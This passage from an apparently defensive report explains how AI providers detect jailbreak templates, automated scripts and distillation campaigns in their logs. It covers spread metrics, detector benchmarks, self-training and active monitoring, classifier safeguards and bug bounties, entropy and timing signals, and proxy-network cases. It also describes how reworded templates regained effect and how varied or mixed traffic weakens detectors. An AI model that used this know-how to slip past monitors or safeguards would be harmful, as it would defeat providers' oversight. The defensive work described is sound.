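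Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, drew on 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. They compared jailbreaks with normal conversations on twelve measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and how predictable the text was. They used a statistic called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

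Here X is the value for a random jailbreak and Y the value for a random normal conversation. A δ of 0 means neither tends to be higher. Length differed most, with a δ of 0.20 for successful jailbreaks, so the jailbreak would be longer in about 60% of random pairs. Nearly all the other differences were negligible.

In the WildChat data, users' messages stayed about equally toxic over time, while the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues conclude that people are not inventing ever more complex jailbreaks and that defences are improving.

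Their definition of a jailbreak makes the first conclusion doubtful. They count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's message and the reply as toxic, whatever the user intended. This definition would include an exchange of insults but might miss a polite request that succeeded in getting dangerous instructions. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that users had labelled as jailbreaks, and found that these prompts were about 1.5 times as long as ordinary ones and grew longer during 2023. The improvement in replies is also dated, since it happened in the first months of the WildChat data.

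The defences that a template has to get past have changed more clearly since 2023. Shen and colleagues found five templates that got answers to more than 95% of forbidden questions on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest had been online for over 240 days. Those templates only had to overcome the model's own training. Some providers now add separate classifiers that check requests and replies on the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic reports that its first generation of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

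Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge to defeat an earlier version of the classifiers with questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past them on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight, which took them about 50 hours on average. The report also notes that effective public jailbreaks were still plentiful in 2025 for most models without such classifiers.

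### Measuring a template's spread

A provider can measure in its own log what researchers have to guess from forum posts. Let A(t) be the number of distinct accounts that send a template on day t. Five measurements are useful:

- First sighting is the date of the earliest copy in the log. If the provider deletes text after 30 days, a template that went unnoticed for two months will seem to be at most 30 days old. Saving a fingerprint of each repeated text as it arrives, with a date, avoids this.
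- Distinct accounts per day is A(t) itself. It shows how widely people are using the template, regardless of how often each person repeats it.
- Growth rate is r = ln(A(t₂)/A(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁). If a template goes from 5 accounts a day to 40 in a week, r = ln(8)/7 ≈ 0.30 per day, and the number doubles every ln(2)/0.30 ≈ 2.3 days. A rise from one account to three could easily be chance.
- Mutation is how far current copies have moved from the first confirmed version. One measure is 1 minus their average similarity to it, with payloads removed. If the average similarity falls from 0.95 to 0.70, mutation rises from 0.05 to 0.30.
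- Decay after a fix is the fall in the number of accounts, or in the share of attempts that succeed, once the provider has blocked the template. If A(t) drops from 80 to 20 in six days, its half-life is three days.

Suppose one template appears in 40 requests from 40 accounts, and another appears in 500 requests from a single account. The first is probably more urgent, despite its lower volume. If the 40 accounts belong to unconnected people, they most likely found the template in a public post, and others will find it too. Banning all 40 accounts would do little to stop the spread, so the provider has to block the template itself.

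The 500 requests might come from someone testing small variations, an authorized security tester, or a company whose software puts the same text around every customer's question. A reviewer can probably tell which by examining one account. If it belongs to an abuser, banning it may end the problem, at least until the person opens another.

Counting requests alone would hide this difference. If all 540 requests used the same template, one account would have sent 93% of them, and a reviewer might dismiss the whole group as one person's experiment. Excluding the busiest account would reveal the other 40 requests.

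Forty accounts that use the same template can all belong to one person. The people who tested Brown and colleagues' online monitor, for example, often retried a jailbreak under another ID. Before concluding that a template has become public, a provider needs evidence that the accounts belong to different people, such as different payment details and sign-up dates.

Decay can be misleading unless the provider also measures mutation. Shen and colleagues tried templates from the larger communities on three versions of GPT-3.5. On average, the templates got answers to 69% of forbidden questions on the March 2023 version and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the November version. The November model even refused to answer 1 + 1 when the question was inside one of these templates. The researchers therefore suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognized the templates.

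After a fix, small changes in wording restored much of the jailbreak templates' effect, raising the most effective template's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. A provider that counted only close copies might see the template disappear and assume the problem was over, while people continued to use altered versions.

### Testing detectors against a changing mix of jailbreaks

To measure how such changes affect a detector, Piet and colleagues built a benchmark called JailbreaksOverTime. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' dataset, and the other 3,000 come from a simulation.

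The simulation uses JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on whether jailbreaks worked. Piet and colleagues recovered the vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site and simulated two kinds of user. Novices choose among the well-known templates, while experienced users choose those that are gaining votes fastest:

P_novice(i) = v_i / Σ_j v_j

P_experienced(i) = v′_i / Σ_j v′_j

Here v_i is template i's upvotes minus its downvotes, and v′_i is how fast that number is rising. Negative values count as zero. Suppose one template has 300 net votes and gains one a day, while another has 60 and gains nine a day. A novice picks the first template with probability 300/360, or 83%, and an experienced user with probability 1/10, or 10%. The simulation draws ten jailbreaks a day, each equally likely to come from a novice or an experienced user, so the first template would supply about 47%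 of them.

The simulation then gives each jailbreak its own harmful payload. The mix of jailbreaks changes plausibly over time, but the curve shows votes on a website, and nobody knows how closely they followed real use. The number of jailbreaks is also the same every day. The simulation ignores votes from before a template's most popular day, so it leaves out the early growth that a provider would most like to catch.

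Piet and colleagues adapted Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to detect jailbreaks by training it on the first month of data. When they left the detector unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

People could label each week's prompts and retrain the detector, but that would be far too expensive for a large service. Piet and colleagues tried self-training, in which the detector supplies the labels:

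1. People label the first month's prompts, and the detector learns from them.
2. In the following week, the detector labels each new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
3. At the end of the week, those prompts and labels join the training data, and a new detector trains on the whole set.
4. The new detector labels the next week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

Retraining a detector on its own labels works when jailbreaks change slowly. If someone revises part of a familiar template, the detector probably still recognizes the rest and labels the new version correctly. Retraining on the revised wording then helps it recognize the next revision.

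With weekly retraining, self-training cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining on human labels did no better. The method was less successful with less initial data or longer gaps between rounds:

| First period labelled by people | Retraining | False-positive rate | Detection without retraining | With self-labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
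| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Retraining on fewer prompts to save money also made the detector slightly worse. When Piet and colleagues retrained it on only the half of the data it was least certain about, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 98.0% for a detector they never retrained.

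The 99.7% is probably higher than a provider could expect on live traffic. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks use only 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average, and a retrained detector's training data often already includes the same template with another payload. The benchmark also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to mislead it.

Jailbreaks make up about 17% of the benchmark but may be only about 0.3% of real prompts. At that rate, a million real prompts would contain about 3,000 jailbreaks. A detector with the same error rates as on the benchmark would correctly label about 2,990 of them but also label nearly 1,000 harmless prompts as jailbreaks. About a quarter of the prompts labeled as jailbreaks in the next round of training data would therefore be harmless, compared with about 0.5% on the benchmark. Repeated training on so many errors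 could gradually make the detector worse, which the experiment doesn't test.

### When a new kind of jailbreak appears

Self-training can make a detector less accurate when a jailbreak looks nothing like earlier ones. The detector labels the jailbreak harmless, and retraining on that label trains the next version to label such prompts harmless too.

Piet and colleagues tested detection of unfamiliar jailbreaks with 2,800 prompts from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks that are not in the benchmark. Of the prompts that led to harmful replies, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG.

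They also developed a method that requires no training on jailbreaks, which they call active monitoring. It tests what a suspected template does:

1. Check the model's reply with a toxicity filter, and continue only if the filter flags it as harmful.
2. Ask a language model to separate the template from its payload.
3. Put ten known harmful requests into the template, one at a time. Each asks for a different kind of harm, and the test model normally refuses all of them.
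4. Send the ten prompts to the test model, Mistral-7B, and have the filter classify the replies.
5. Count the different kinds of harm in the replies, and flag the template if there are at least five.

Counting different kinds of harm helps separate reusable templates from other prompts that produce harmful replies. A long violent story, for example, may lead the model to continue it whatever request replaces the original. All ten replies would then be violent, so the prompt would score only 1. A template that no longer works would score 0, because the model would refuse every request. A strong reusable template could score 10.

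Active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful replies, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The miss rate rises to 18.5% when failed jailbreaks are included, because the first step deliberately discards them. Monitoring would probably still detect a widely used template soon, when one of its users got a harmful reply.

The method did much better than the self-trained detector on the unfamiliar attacks, catching 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG prompts. Most of its misses occurred because the language model failed to separate the template from the payload when part of the prompt was nonsense. Its accuracy on the main benchmark stayed constant over the ten months.

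False alarms had two main causes. Mistral sometimes answered a harmful request without any jailbreak, and the toxicity filter flagged harmless text for words such as "wound". The choice of test model also matters, because a template may work on a small open model but fail on the provider's own model, or the reverse.

Adding active monitoring to the self-trained detector raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. In the example with a million prompts, it would catch about three more jailbreaks but flag about 1,000 more harmless prompts, which would be a poor tradeoff on ordinary traffic. Active monitoring is better suited to finding a few suspicious new templates for human analysts, who can add the confirmed ones to the detector's training data.

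### Learning from one example

After an analyst confirms a new jailbreak, the provider may have only one or two examples to train on. Peng and colleagues had a language model write variants. The model first summarized how the observed jailbreak worked, then wrote versions in the same style for other harmful requests. They generated 1,000 variants for each attack strategy and trained a classifier on these and harmless prompts from WildChat.

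Given one example of each of six strategies, the classifier cut the success rate of further attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 240. For deliberately altered versions of the strategies, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. Across both groups, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the classifier had no generated variants of the examples, and 1.3% of the time when it had all 1,000 variants of each.

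The training caused only a small increase in refusals of harmless prompts. But the harmless prompts in both the training data and the test came from WildChat, so a provider with different traffic might see more false alarms.

Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognize a harmful reply after sending it, even if checking every reply in advance would be too slow or expensive. The provider could do this by monitoring stored conversations. The approach is best suited to abuse that requires many replies, because blocking a template later can't take back a dangerous answer that someone already has.

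### How laboratories close a shared jailbreak

Anthropic put this approach into its 2025 safeguards for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It looks for jailbreaks in several ways:

- Classifiers that are too slow for live use check conversations afterwards.
- Outside companies watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys.
- A bug bounty pays from $1,500 to $26,000 for a jailbreak that works on many questions about these weapons.

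The bug bounty also tests Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic knows that the participants are trying to get past the safeguards, so it can check how many of them its classifiers flag. It also uses the programme as a central channel for reports of jailbreaks that are already public.

Government testers in the US and UK are another source of jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, the testers built a system that automatically refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic is using the result to improve its safeguards.

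To test how quickly it could respond, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier system and split them into an earlier and a later half. After it trained a classifier on generated variants of the earlier prompts, the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it another one or two hours. Deploying it can take days, and Anthropic expects many such fixes to take one to ten days in total.

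Both halves came from the same testing exercise, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a new public jailbreak would. The fix also raised the false-positive rate on a set of difficult but legitimate biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more harmless biology questions to the training data could lower the rate.

In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak for these weapons questions would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It based this on how hard such jailbreaks were to find and how quickly it thought it could block them.

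Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's response after Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the US government responded to the researchers' report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government had lifted the controls. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

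In June 2026, SecurityWeek covered a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the researcher had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, and had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious harms. According to Anthropic, the technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. This shows why a laboratory has to assess what a reported jailbreak achieves as well as whether it works.

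Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, to help decide which reports are urgent. It rates how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to obtain. A technique that is already public gets the full score for ease of obtaining it, and a log showing many independent accounts using the same template would be good evidence for that score. But a jailbreak that provides nothing attackers couldn't already get elsewhere receives the lowest severity rating, however many people use it.

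Laboratories also have to make sure that old jailbreaks don't start working again on new models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier testing on it, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of risky requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. For those users, a template may fail even before OpenAI has found it and added it to a detector.

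## Low variety within a session as a sign of automation

A person who uses a chatbot for an hour usually makes several kinds of request, while a simple script repeats the same kind. Session entropy measures how varied a session's requests are. A provider needs only the session's prompts and a way to sort them into groups to calculate it.

Low variety within a session suggests that a program is sending the requests. It is much weaker evidence of abuse, because businesses buy API access so that their programs can send requests. No one appears to have published a test of session entropy on a provider's own logs. The nearest evidence comes from chat rooms in 2007, a forum for AI agents and a set of decoy servers that recorded automated probing.

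### Entropy in bits

The provider first sorts a session's prompts by template or by topic. If p_i is the share of prompts in group i, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A session scores 0 bits if all its prompts belong to one group. The score rises with the number of groups and with how evenly the prompts are spread over them.

Suppose 95 of a session's 100 prompts share one template and the other 5 are unique. The large group contributes −0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.07 bits to the entropy. Each unique prompt contributes 0.01 × log₂ 100 ≈ 0.066 bits, or 0.33 for all five, so the total is about 0.40 bits. If the 100 prompts were spread evenly over 20 topics, the entropy would be log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits.

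The scores are easier to compare when converted to 2^H, the number of equally common groups that would produce the same entropy. This is about 1.3 for the first session and 20 for the second.

The score depends on how the provider groups the prompts. A script that translates 100 news articles with one fixed instruction scores 0 bits when its prompts are grouped by template, but its topics may vary widely. Someone collecting answers to math problems may use 100 different wordings for one topic, so it helps to calculate scores by both template and topic. A grouping rule that is too strict puts every prompt in its own group, so any session of 100 prompts scores 6.64 bits, while a rule that is too loose puts all the prompts in one group and gives 0 bits.

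### Why short sessions score low

A session of N prompts can't have more than N groups, so its entropy can't exceed log₂ N. A session of five prompts has an entropy of at most 2.32 bits, even if every prompt is on a different topic. A provider that flagged every session below 3 bits would therefore flag all sessions of seven prompts or fewer.

Small samples also tend to miss a user's rarer topics, which lowers the score further. The Miller–Madow correction adds back the average size of this error:

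H_corrected = H + (K − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here K is the number of groups that appear in the session. The correction raises the entropy estimate for the 0.40-bit session to 0.44 bits and the estimate for the five unrelated prompts from 2.32 to 2.90 bits. The 2.90 is still far below 4.32 bits, the true entropy of a user who spreads requests evenly over 20 topics, so the correction alone doesn't make short and long sessions comparable.

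Another option is to divide by the maximum possible score:

H_normalised = H / log₂ N

The five unrelated prompts now score 1, the highest possible value. The session with 95 copies scores 0.06, and the one with 20 topics scores 0.65. But this form gives long sessions lower scores. If the user with 20 topics sends 10,000 prompts, the normalised score falls to 0.33, although the user's habits haven't changed.

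Comparing samples of equal size is fairer. A provider could draw 20 prompts at random from every session, average the entropy over many draws, and give no score to sessions with fewer than 20.

### Measures that need no groups

The simplest alternative is the share of distinct prompts, which is the number of different texts divided by the number of requests. It takes almost no computation, but one changed character makes a prompt count as new. Replacing numbers, names and random strings with placeholders before counting partly solves this.

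Compression measures repetition inside the prompts as well. A program such as gzip replaces text it has recently seen with a short reference to the earlier copy. The compression ratio is

r = compressed size / original size

Gzip usually compresses ordinary English prose to between a third and a half of its original size. A hundred copies of a 2,000-character template, each with a different 100-character payload, might shrink to about 5%. Short texts compress poorly, so the samples compared must be similar in length. Gzip only finds repeats within about 32,000 characters, so it would miss a template that recurs at longer intervals.

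Compression can be a misleading measure of variety for coding agents, which resend the conversation so far with every request. *TraceLab* (2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers. The median request contained about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and only 875 new tokens. Compressing whole requests would make these sessions look almost entirely repetitive, so a detector should examine only the new text.

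The spread of embeddings measures variety of meaning. If each of a session's n embeddings has length 1 and **ē** is their average, the spread is

S = [n / (n − 1)] × (1 − |**ē**|²)

Spread equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity between different prompts. The two questions about restarting a router have a similarity of 0.96 and so a spread of 0.04, while the router question and the request for a sonnet have a similarity of 0 and a spread of 1. The provider can compute spread from a running total of the embeddings, without comparing every pair of prompts. Spread is less sensitive to wording than the distinct share, but it is also low for a person who spends a whole evening on one subject.

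### The timing of chat bots

The gaps between requests can reveal that a program sent them, even when the text varies. In their influential 2008 paper *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues tested this idea on Yahoo! chat rooms, where bots posted spam links among human conversations. They collected 1,440 hours of logs from August and November 2007 and spent about 100 hours labelling the users by hand. The logs held about 343,000 messages from people and 87,000 from bots.

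Researchers sorted the gaps between a user's messages into bins and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. A bot that posts every 40 seconds puts nearly all its gaps in one bin, so its entropy is close to 0. They did the same with message lengths.

Plain entropy ignores order. If a bot's gaps alternate between 10 and 60 seconds, each length occurs half the time and the entropy is 1 bit, although anyone could predict the next gap. Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that remains once the previous value is known:

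H(X₂ | X₁) = H(X₁, X₂) − H(X₁)

For the alternating bot, the two possible pairs of gaps are equally common, so the result is 1 − 1 = 0.

Longer patterns require longer sequences, which creates a problem with limited data. Most long sequences occur only once in a sample, so each appears to determine what comes next, and the conditional entropy falls towards 0 even for random gaps. Gianvecchio and colleagues used a correction from earlier work on nerve signals:

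CCE(m) = CE(m) + u(m) × H(X₁)

Here CE(m) is the conditional entropy estimated from sequences of length m, and u(m) is the share of those sequences that occur only once. As m grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The estimate is the smallest CCE over all lengths.

Each test used samples of 100 messages, so session length could not affect the score. Gianvecchio and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 1% of human training samples fell below them. The table shows the share of test samples that each measure flagged.

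| Sender | Entropy of gaps | Corrected conditional entropy of gaps | Entropy of lengths | Corrected conditional entropy of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots with a fixed timer | 100% | 100% | 80% | 74% |
| Bots with a random timer | 100% | 89% | 31% at most | 12% at most |
| Bots that answer other users | 3% | 13% | 27% | 100% |
| Bots that replay human messages | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

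Random timers did little to disguise bots. Some bots waited 40, 64 or 88 seconds at random, and others waited any length of time between 45 and 125 seconds. People's delays varied far more, with many short ones and a few very long ones.

Bots that waited for a person to write something had gaps between messages that resembled a person's, so the gap tests missed most of them. But their messages came from templates, so the order of the message lengths revealed them. Replay bots copied human text but posted it on a timer, so their timing revealed them. A detector that flagged a sample if any of the four measures was low caught every bot sample and wrongly flagged 17 of 1,713 human samples (1%).

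The entropy tests also provided labels for training a faster detector, a text classifier that needed only 25 messages per user. It caught every bot sample, with one false alarm. A classifier trained on hand-labelled messages from August caught only 27% of November's fixed-timer bots, because most of those bots' messages came from new versions.

Gianvecchio and colleagues expanded their list of bot types from 14 to 16 in *Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (2011). *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* applied the idea to Twitter, using data on more than 500,000 accounts. It combined entropy with account details and the text of tweets to separate people, bots and "cyborgs", which mix human and automated posting.

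### Later timing tests

Many recent studies use a simpler measure, the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between events divided by their average. It is 0 for a perfectly regular timer and 1 for events that occur independently at a constant average rate.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the coefficient of variation of the time between posts to study Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. The agents' software woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li expected irregular posts to come from agents that a person was prompting. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% had a coefficient below 0.5, and Li treated them as autonomous. Another 54.8% had a coefficient above 1, which suggested human involvement, and 29.9% fell in between.

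A 44-hour shutdown of the forum happened to provide a partial check, because people had to reconnect their agents by hand afterward. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the forum reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This is consistent with people closely supervising the irregular agents, but it doesn't show that the label is right for any particular agent.

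Many accounts have too little history for such a test. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), only about 39% of the agents had the three posts needed to calculate the coefficient. Even three posts give only two gaps between posts, which is hardly enough to establish a rhythm.

Automation can also make timing more irregular. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents can pay people to do tasks. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. If a program sends a rapid burst and then nothing for a day, the gaps between its requests have a very high coefficient of variation, so Li's rule would classify it as human. A detector therefore has to measure the length of the gaps as well as their regularity.

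The time a language model takes to answer varies, which can hide a script's regular pauses between requests. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, notes that most scripts wait for a complete answer before sending the next request. Suppose three answers take 2, 11 and 5 seconds to generate, and the script pauses for one second after each. The gaps from the start of one request to the start of the next are 3, 12 and 6 seconds, which look irregular, but the gap between the end of each answer and the next request is always one second. A provider can calculate this second gap only if its log records when each answer finished.

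### What automated probing looks like

The best public sample of repetitive prompts comes from servers that had no legitimate users. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoy servers that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama has no login by default, and many people leave it open to the internet. The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 IP addresses between June 29 and September 20, 2026.

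About 79% of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its software version. Almost 53,000 went to the text-generation endpoint. The table shows some of the main kinds of prompts sent there.

| What the prompt asked for | Requests | Different texts | Distinct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 31,639 | 2,674 | 8.5% |
| Repetition of a given word or number | 5,592 | 35 | 0.6% |
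| Facts about the model or system | 3,753 | 50 | 1.3% |
| Reversal of a string of letters | 1,536 | 1,531 | 99.7% |
| A reply to a greeting | 1,247 | 21 | 1.7% |

Elzer and colleagues think the simple tasks were probably checks that the server worked, or attempts to identify the model behind it. The repetition requests had the low variety that a detector looks for, with each text arriving about 160 times on average. The reversal requests were just as mechanical, but nearly every one contained a new random string, so counting distinct texts makes them look more varied than almost any human session. Replacing the strings with a placeholder would remove most of that variety.

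Elzer and colleagues sorted the prompts to this endpoint into eleven categories. The entropy over those categories is about 1.94 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits of an even split among four categories, even though the prompts came from more than a thousand addresses. The categories are broad, however, and finer ones would give a higher entropy.

Those figures describe pooled traffic. Session entropy would have been useless for most individual senders, because the median address sent only two or three requests to a given decoy, although the busiest sent tens of thousands. For the decoys that tracked sessions, Elzer and colleagues defined a session as requests from one IP address and one type of client software, ending after 30 minutes without a request. They have published the data, so other researchers could calculate entropy for each session.

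Decoys can't show how often a detector would flag legitimate users. A provider might see similar prompts from someone testing stolen account keys, or from a customer's monitoring software that checks every minute whether the service works.

### A fall from the account's own past

An account that has always been repetitive is probably running ordinary software. A sudden fall in variety is more informative, because it might mean that someone has stolen the account's key or that a person who used to chat has started running a script.

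To test for a fall, a provider can divide the account's history into blocks of 100 prompts and calculate the entropy of each. It then compares the newest block with the older ones:

p = (1 + number of past blocks with entropy at or below the new score) / (1 + number of past blocks)

If there are 19 past blocks and the new one scores lower than all of them, p = 1/20 = 0.05, which would be reasonable evidence about one account. But a provider that tested 100,000 unchanged accounts at this level every week would get about 5,000 false alarms each time. A threshold of one in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 past blocks, which hardly any account has. The test is therefore better for ranking accounts or adding to other evidence than for triggering action on its own.

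The formula also assumes that past blocks are comparable with the new one, but ordinary routines can make them differ. Anthropic's June 2026 report on how people use Claude found that tax-related conversations in the US were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An accountant's usage could become much less varied that week because of tax work. Comparing weekdays with weekdays helps with weekly routines but not with yearly ones.

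A gradual fall may never produce one striking block. A cumulative sum, a standard method from factory quality control, adds up small shortfalls:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + μ − H_t − k)

Here μ is the account's usual entropy, H_t is its entropy in week t, and k is a shortfall small enough to ignore. Suppose μ is 4 bits, k is 0.25, and the entropy in three successive weeks is 3.5, 3.4 and 3.3. The running sum of the shortfalls, each reduced by k, rises from 0.25 to 0.60 and then 1.05, so an alarm set at 1 would go off in the third week. The provider can keep the weekly entropies after deleting the prompts.

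Entropy alone misses a change from one narrow activity to another. An account that used to translate product descriptions and now collects answers to chemistry questions may have the same entropy in both periods. The MMD test that Liu and colleagues used on windows of traffic could detect such a change if the provider used the account's own past as the reference. However, they tested it only against a shared pool of normal queries. No comparison with an account's own past works if the account has been abusive from its first day.

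### Lawful automation

Low variety is normal for many paying customers. A shop that labels 10,000 product reviews as positive or negative may put each one in the same template, which gives a template entropy of 0. *Shift Parallelism* (2025) describes production workloads in which such batch jobs send thousands to millions of requests at once. Coding agents are also automated, but they send a few requests in a loop as they revise a program.

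Timing is no better at separating these customers from abusers. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a company that runs models for others in *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026). When a user sent another request to the same model, it arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one about half the time. A rule that treated gaps under a second as suspicious would flag at least half of this traffic. The median gap also fell towards early 2026, perhaps because more people were using agents, so a threshold based on older data would flag more and more users.

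Nixon and colleagues have released a year of records that include user identifiers, times and token counts but no prompts. Researchers could use them to measure the entropy of request lengths and of the gaps between requests in real provider traffic. Without the prompts, they couldn't calculate the entropy of topics or templates, and the records don't label abusive users.

According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, the ten most common work tasks made up 33% of traffic on its API in February, compared with 19% on its consumer site. These figures cover all traffic on each product, so they don't show how varied a typical session is. Even so, a variety threshold set on consumer chats would probably flag far too many API customers.

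The same report found that Claude Code had grown to a large share of the API traffic it sampled. The tool splits a job into small calls, which Anthropic's system labels as separate tasks, so one developer fixing one program can appear to have a wide range of interests. *TraceLab* found an average of 8.8 model calls for each task a user set, so counting calls gives a very different result from counting what the person typed. In Anthropic's June data, the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained one human prompt, and a session with one prompt always has an entropy of 0.

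Agents also make sessions harder to define. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of a coding agent from a 24-hour period, along with sessions of two other agents, and found that the agents spent far more time idle than working. A provider that ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity may split one job into several sessions, each too short to score reliably.

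A provider can reduce these errors by comparing each account with similar ones, such as batch customers with other batch customers. It can also give low variety more weight on a free chat website, where scripts are less expected and may break the rules, than on an API built for them. A reviewer still has to find out what the program is doing. Researchers who run a standard math benchmark on a model have a legitimate reason to send a narrow stream of questions, but Khilar found that such runs set off a test for distillation as often as distillation did.

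### When a program writes varied prompts

The chat bots of 2007 already varied their messages with synonyms and random letters. A language model can do this much better by writing every prompt from scratch. The share of distinct prompts then approaches 100%, each prompt may form its own template group, and the text compresses about as well as ordinary prose. All three measures depend on repeated wording, so they are much less useful against anyone who uses a model to write the prompts.

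Rephrasing prompts is less effective at evading measures based on meaning than those based on wording. In Khilar's simulated distillation campaigns, rephrasing each math problem four ways lowered the detection rate of a topic-based test of account groups only from 88% to 80%. But such a test can miss abusers who collect data on many subjects or automate spam about products as different as mortgages and dog food, because their requests don't share a narrow topic.

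High variety can also be suspicious. If an account's owner resells access, the account's requests may cover more topics, languages and writing styles in a day than any one person's would. Their timing may also look human, since people are typing them. An office that shares one account would produce much the same pattern.

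## What scraping and distillation campaigns leave in the logs

Since February 2026, Anthropic, Google and the US government have published reports on real distillation campaigns, so the signals can now be judged against real cases as well as simulations. Some campaigns sent millions of requests containing the same text. Others sent a few ordinary requests a day from each of thousands of accounts, whose payment, network and sign-up details were probably better clues than anything in the prompts. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the targeted companies, which have not released the underlying logs.

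### Proxy networks and the February campaigns

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there usually go through a proxy service, or "transfer station", which opens accounts with Anthropic and resells access. These services use false identities, stolen payment cards and API keys taken from real companies. When Anthropic bans an account, the service replaces it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns that the company attributes to three Chinese developers. The campaigns generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

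The prompts concentrated on a few abilities, mainly coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights grounded in real data. Any business might send such a prompt once, but variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. This mixing makes each account look more normal and weakens tests of pooled traffic, such as the MMD window test.

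To work out who was behind each campaign, Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers through the metadata. Moonshot used several types of account on different access routes, which made the campaign harder to recognize as one operation, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic checked the campaign's timing against the company's published product plans.

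A shared card can show that two accounts are connected, and a match with an employee's profile can point to a company. Neither shows what the company did with Claude's replies, because a usage log ends when the provider sends the reply. The prompts sometimes contain evidence of this. Anthropic later reported that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, had used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to monitor training runs.

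### Alibaba's fixed prompt and Moonshot's relay

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese developers. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, more than nine times the total for the three February campaigns.

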